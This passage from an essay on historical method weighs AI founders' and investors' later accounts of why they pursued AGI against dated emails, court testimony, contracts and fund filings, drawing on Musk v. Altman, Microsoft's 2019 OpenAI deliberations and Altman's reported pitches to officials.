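Such a story is more convincing when it includes what the person did next. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, at Camp David in June 1983. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few days later whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

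Specialists had been warning about those computers since the 1960s, and the film's writers had consulted one of these specialists, so Reagan might eventually have signed a similar directive without seeing the film. But researchers can look in the files for the question, the answer and the directive in that story. Reed didn't mention Biden asking for anything after the film ended.

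## What do executives and investors say, and what do their records show?

Historians could trace what followed Reagan's question about *WarGames* because the government eventually opened its files. A lawsuit can make a company's files public sooner. The emails in which OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 about who should control AGI are already public, mostly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The government's antitrust case against Google produced a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer explained why he worried about falling behind.

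All these emails predate ChatGPT, so their writers didn't know which companies would succeed. But the writers often wanted something from the recipient, and lawyers chose which emails to file.

### Who had the idea for OpenAI?

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports his testimony at the trial in Oakland, California. He said he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all of the initial funding. He also said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an often-told story.

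The earliest email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from Sam Altman to Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

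| Later account | Dated record | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Musk had the idea (Musk's testimony) | Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015 | Poor, unless Musk had suggested it earlier in person |
| Musk specifically chose a nonprofit (Musk's testimony) | Altman proposed a nonprofit. That November, Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better | Poor |
| Page's insult was the reason for OpenAI (Musk's testimony) | Emails up to March 2018 often mention Google and DeepMind, but not Page | Good on the fear of Google, unclear on the insult |
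| OpenAI changed its structure to attract capital (OpenAI's later account) | Emails from 2017 discuss the cost of computers, but also the founders' hopes of financial return | Good, but incomplete |

The insult is also hard to date. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument with Page in 2013, while The New York Times places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If it happened at the party, it came after both Altman's proposal and Musk's June 24 reply of "Agree on all" to a more detailed plan. Musk and Page may have argued several times, and Musk could have merged the arguments into one, as John Dean did with his meetings with Nixon. But Musk had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, so an insult in 2015 can't have started his fear.

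Altman's own influences are better documented. In two blog posts in early 2015, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a nonprofit that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

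This is some of the best evidence that people who warned about AGI also helped to start the race to build it. The tweet alone would be weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky wants to stop AGI and Altman may have enjoyed telling him that he had hastened it. But the blog posts show that Altman knew the argument and had repeated it in public three months before he wrote to Musk. They don't show how much the argument influenced him, and he might have started an AI company anyway, since he was already investing in many new technologies.

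In the May email, Altman may also have been telling Musk what Musk wanted to hear. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, say in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he presented himself to Musk, and to the frightened researchers he hoped to recruit, as someone who shared their fears. The blog posts are some evidence that he didn't invent these fears for Musk, though the posts may have attracted the same people.

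### What the founders believed in private

The emails are strong evidence that several founders held the strategic view of AGI well before it was common. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In a December 2018 email, which Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

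OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave technical reasons for expecting AGI. In July 2017 he wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster computers would allow bigger breakthroughs. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, which was far too optimistic.

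Sutskever asked for money in the same email, including for an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors. A forecast of AGI made that request more attractive. His and Brockman's email of September 20, 2017, is more convincing evidence of sincerity, because sending it risked Musk's funding. They told Musk that the company structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an AGI dictatorship, and that it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

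Sutskever and Brockman had a personal reason to resist Musk's control, since they would have lost power to him. They also admitted in that email that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. OpenAI later left this out and emphasized a more respectable motive, saying it had to change its structure to attract the capital its mission needed. The emails support that explanation too, so both motives were probably present.

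The founders' public reasons for openness were also incomplete. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was the best way to benefit the world for the time being. Two months earlier, Sutskever had told colleagues that sharing everything was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. A researcher relying on interviews from 2016 would have heard Brockman's reason but probably not Sutskever's.

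### Testimony under oath

Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days, far longer than most executives would give a researcher. Courts can order witnesses to appear, lying under oath is a crime, and the opposing lawyers have read the documents. At the trial, for example, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had to discuss a March 2018 email in which he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans to make money. GeekWire reports that he had never addressed it in public.

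Critical oral history, like a trial, confronts people with their documents, but its organizers want to find out what happened rather than win a case. Musk accused OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, of asking leading questions, and the judge said the rules allowed them. Musk also complained that Savitt kept cutting him off, and the judge admonished Savitt for it. A researcher would have let Musk finish, because an unplanned remark at the end of an answer can be the most useful part.

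According to Courthouse News, Savitt wanted to show that Musk had known about plans for a profit-making arm all along, and called Musk's change of position "a tale of two Elons". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk recalls that the founders discussed such an arm early on and that he wasn't opposed to it. The lawyers had little reason to press Musk on when he came to believe in AGI because, unlike these questions, it didn't matter legally. The judge also limited what an expert witness could say about the risk of extinction.

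Some of Musk's courtroom claims would need checking against other sources. Axios reports that he described meeting President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI. The Obama White House published many of its visitor records, which could help confirm that a meeting took place.

After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the judge accepted the finding on May 18 and dismissed his claims. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account of the founding is true, and the exhibits and transcripts are more useful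 to historians.

### Why did Microsoft invest in OpenAI?

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced the money as support for building beneficial AGI. When Microsoft announced a much larger investment in January 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the companies had come together around "a shared ambition" to advance AI research responsibly and make AI widely available (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

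Scott had given a different reason at the time. On June 12, 2019, about six weeks before the first investment, he sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email that is now a court exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott wrote that he had made a mistake in being highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing stunts. He began to take them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models. After looking into the gap between Google and Microsoft, he became "very, very worried".

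One reason Scott gave was that Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though Google had published the design. Meanwhile, Google had been putting the model into its products and moving on to larger models. He also thought Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good" and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

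An executive's account of changing his mind rarely dates from so close to the event. A failure in his own company helped convince Scott, a detail he might have left out of a later interview because it is technical and slightly embarrassing. But the belief he adopted was about large language models and Google, and AGI does not appear in the visible text.

Most of the four pages are blacked out, so he may have discussed AGI in a passage nobody outside the case can read. Judging by the exhibit number, Google's lawyers seem to have introduced the email, and they would have had reason to choose one in which a rival praised Google's technology.

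Nadella's reply to Scott's email suggests that he already wanted Microsoft to invest in AI. He forwarded the email to the company's chief financial officer and called it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". That makes it doubtful that the exchange ultimately started Microsoft's AI investment, as Confino (2024) writes. The email may have done more to persuade the finance department than to persuade Nadella.

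An earlier email, quoted by TechCentral.ie, is the first record of Nadella hearing OpenAI's claims about AGI. He wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. Microsoft declined to invest and changed its mind only about a year and a half later. Fear of Google came shortly before the investment.

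Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is further evidence of what Microsoft believed. Its rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to declare that AGI had been reached. A company convinced that its future depended on AGI would probably not have accepted this exclusion without resisting. Microsoft may have thought AGI too unlikely to matter, or it may have expected to renegotiate. In October 2025 it did obtain rights to models built after AGI, a change worth asking about in an interview.

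By April 2022 Nadella's concern had changed somewhat. As Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft, GeekWire reports. In the 1980s IBM let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Nadella's fear resembles the strategic view of AGI, because both involve one firm gaining a lasting advantage. But he could have got it from the history of his industry, without expecting AGI.

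The Next Web treats one email as Microsoft's whole motive when it claims that Microsoft invested because Nadella thought the company would otherwise become irrelevant. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that also set a financial goal. The $92 billion target isn't a clear measure of Microsoft's confidence in AI, because press reports from January 2023 gave $92 billion as the limit on its profits under the contract.

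Musk testified that Nadella was involved only because of him, and claimed Nadella had said so. Musk may well have helped start the relationship, since Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016, when he was its most famous backer. But the later emails contain little evidence that his enthusiasm persuaded Nadella to spend a billion dollars.

### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker report by Farrow and Marantz about claims Altman made to US intelligence officials in 2017. Altman told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised evidence but never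 provided it. The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project, and one later called the claim a "sales pitch".

Calendars from 2017 would show that these officials heard Altman's claim, but not that they rejected it. They may still have left more interested in AGI, because they could disbelieve his story about China and accept that the technology would be powerful. An interviewer should ask them about each belief separately.

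The officials' memories also need checking. By 2026 many people distrusted Altman, so having seen through him in 2017 made an official look good. Farrow said on the radio that Altman's rivals had been spreading damaging rumors about him, and that months of reporting turned up no evidence for some rumors that people in the industry treated as common knowledge. The claim about China is more credible because it involves officials who took part in the meetings, but a note from 2017 would be better evidence. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, and Altman himself more than a dozen times, so their notes may show where the accounts conflict.

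In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the plan as partly aspirational. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about it on July 21 and said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman answered that OpenAI should change from a nonprofit to a business and then to a "government project", but he gave no date for the last step.

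Altman wasn't on that thread, but his colleagues were clearly discussing the idea of government involvement. The dates of his meetings with the officials would help narrow down the explanation. He may have turned a public plan into a secret project if they met after July, but if they met earlier, he must have heard something else or made it up. Kanchwala suggests that Altman deliberately exaggerated or invented the threat, but the account doesn't establish what he believed.

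### The call with Donald Trump

A few days before Trump's second inauguration, in January 2025, Altman spoke to him by phone for 25 minutes. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reports that Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term. He also told Trump that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers so they could reach AGI before Chinese competitors. The day after the inauguration, Trump announced the deal, called Stargate, at the White House with Altman standing behind him. Business Standard carries a longer version of the same report, so it isn't a second source for the call.

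The report is plausible because Altman was making the same forecast in public. Sherwood News describes an interview in which he predicted that AGI would arrive during the new administration, but admitted he had no precise definition of it. The three people familiar with the call could therefore have been right about his words even if they didn't hear the call themselves.

None of this shows that Trump believed Altman. According to the report, Altman was appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal, and a president can enjoy announcing a large investment without having any view on AGI. The companies had agreed on the deal before the call, so the call can't have caused it. At most, the call affected how Trump presented the deal or how much he cared about helping it along.

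Altman's two pitches were similar, but he asked for different things. In 2017 he wanted public money, so the officials had good reason to investigate. In 2025 private companies had promised the money, and Trump would have had little to lose if he repeated a claim that turned out to be false. Altman may seem to have been more persuasive in 2025 just because Trump had less reason to object.

### What does buying a stake reveal?

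People often treat an investment as proof of belief, because the investor can lose money. How much it proves depends on the possible return. Suppose that an investor either loses everything or gets back *m* times the stake. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the investment breaks even if:

probability of success = 1 ÷ *m*

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who expected either that return or nothing would have needed to believe in only a 1 percent chance of success to expect to break even. Success meant profits, which might not have required AGI. Venture capitalists also make many bets and expect most of them to fail.

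Investors may have reasons to invest other than a belief that AGI is near. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that four or five large companies might invest with returns capped at 50 times, and that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". Companies that wanted an early look at OpenAI's research would have invested even if they thought AGI was fifty years away. Two months earlier, Brockman had told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, but this is a secondhand account of those people's beliefs from someone with an interest in persuading them.

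OpenAI warned investors in its operating agreement that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This is good evidence that investors were told about AGI, but people sign many warnings they don't take seriously. An investor's internal memo estimating what OpenAI would be worth with and without AGI would be much better evidence of what that investor believed.

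### Early backers of DeepMind and Anthropic

Hassabis has often described how hard it was to raise money for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. In the best-known version of the story, he and his co-founder Shane Legg sought out Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Hassabis struck up a conversation with Thiel at a party about chess, which they both played, and pitched the company later. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors.

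Thiel had helped to fund both the conference and Yudkowsky's institute, and he already knew the arguments about AGI. Hassabis was therefore choosing a listener who was likely to be receptive, though the story makes the persuasion look like a matter of charm. In his 2023 tweet, Altman also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded. A researcher testing these accounts would want the 2010 pitch, whatever Founders Fund wrote about it, and interviews with investors who said no. Those investors may be hard to find, because Google bought the company four years later and few people like to recall turning down such an investment.

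Thiel's later statements suggest that he invested without fully sharing the founders' expectations. He told Ross Douthat in a June 2025 interview that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet had, well short of a complete transformation of society. He may have expected more in 2010 and changed his mind, and the investment is compatible with either view.

Some investors put money into AI because they were afraid of it. Musk, another early backer of DeepMind, said in a 2014 television interview that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money. He said this before the quarrels over OpenAI, and the alarm in his 2016 emails is consistent with it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writing, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. His investment in Anthropic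 is good evidence that he thought the company was important, but not that he wanted AGI soon, since he had spent years funding organizations that warned about it.

Anthropic's later investors could have had more ordinary motives. Amazon and Google both put billions of dollars into the company and also sell it computing, so some of the money comes back to them. Marantz describes a popular industry joke about such deals, a picture of an extension cord plugged into itself. A cloud company could make that investment to win a large customer even if it doubted that AGI was coming.

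A document Anthropic used to raise money in 2023 is more informative. According to TechCrunch, which obtained it, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That is the strategic view of AGI, or something very close to it, and investors who read the document were exposed to it. The records of their investment committees, if they ever become public, could show who accepted the view and who simply expected the company to grow.

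### A fund built on an essay

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to build it before China did. He also bet on this forecast by starting an investment fund of the same name, which the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 was managing more than $1.5 billion.

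Large fund managers in the United States must report certain holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so outsiders can compare some of Aschenbrenner's purchases with his essays. In 2025 his fund reported options on Intel shares and a stake in Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that was converting its sites into AI data centers. These purchases fit his argument that AI would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. They would also make sense for an investor who expected a long data center boom but no AGI.

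Bets that pay off only if AGI arrives would reveal more. For example, an investor who expected AGI by 2027 might bet that outsourcing companies would lose most of their business by 2028. But the quarterly reports leave out cash, most private investments and short positions (bets that a share will fall). If a fund owns chipmaker A and has bet against chipmaker B, it may expect only that A will do better than B. A researcher who sees only the stake in A could easily conclude that the fund expects chipmakers in general to do well.

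A fund manager also profits if other investors come to share his view, whether or not it is true, so Aschenbrenner's essays could have raised the value of his fund's holdings. This doesn't make him insincere. Clients agree to leave money with him for years, which is fairly strong evidence that they trust him, but they may trust his judgment about which companies will grow and still think his views on AGI are exaggerated. The best test of his own conviction would be to compare his letters to clients with his trades in the same months.

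### Books based on interviews

Several books contain far more interview material than any academic study of the subject. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, draws on long conversations with Hassabis. Such access lets an author ask about the same event several times and notice when the story changes. It also makes the author dependent on a subject who could stop talking, and whose memories are likely to shape the book's structure. Readers should check whether Mallaby's account of an early pitch comes from Hassabis alone, or also from the investor or a document.

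*The Scaling Era* (2025), by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel with Gavin Leech, is billed as an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025. It consists largely of edited excerpts from Patel's interviews with researchers and executives, which readers can compare with the full episodes online. Because the interviews are dated, they are useful evidence of what people were predicting in 2023 or 2024. Like other podcast interviews, they are less reliable about how the guests first came to believe in AGI.

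Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) has nearly the opposite strengths. Hao interviewed about 260 people, including many current and former OpenAI employees, but the company declined to cooperate. She therefore relied less on Altman and more on people who were willing to talk without permission, who may have been unhappier than their colleagues. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she says that "quasi-religious movements" have developed around AI in Silicon Valley. The founders' emails about an AGI dictatorship partly support this, but much of the private discussion was about hardware, and Sutskever's 2017 argument about training times was a technical one that other researchers could test.

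Careful reporters can also misremember documents they know well. On the radio, Marantz said that Altman's May 2015 email to Musk declared that the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI, but Altman had asked whether starting one would be a good idea. The error is small, but it makes Altman sound more certain than he was, and anyone quoting the broadcast would repeat it.

One of Patel's interviews shows that hearsay can be useful. In 2024 Aschenbrenner told Patel he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI's leaders once planned to start a bidding war for AGI among governments, including those of China and Russia. He hadn't seen the plan himself. Al-Sibai reported the claim in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz published a detailed account from inside the company in The New Yorker. OpenAI told them that the plan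 had been one of many ideas and that nothing came of it, which confirmed that it had been discussed. Aschenbrenner's sources may have been the same people who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz, so the two accounts may not be independent.
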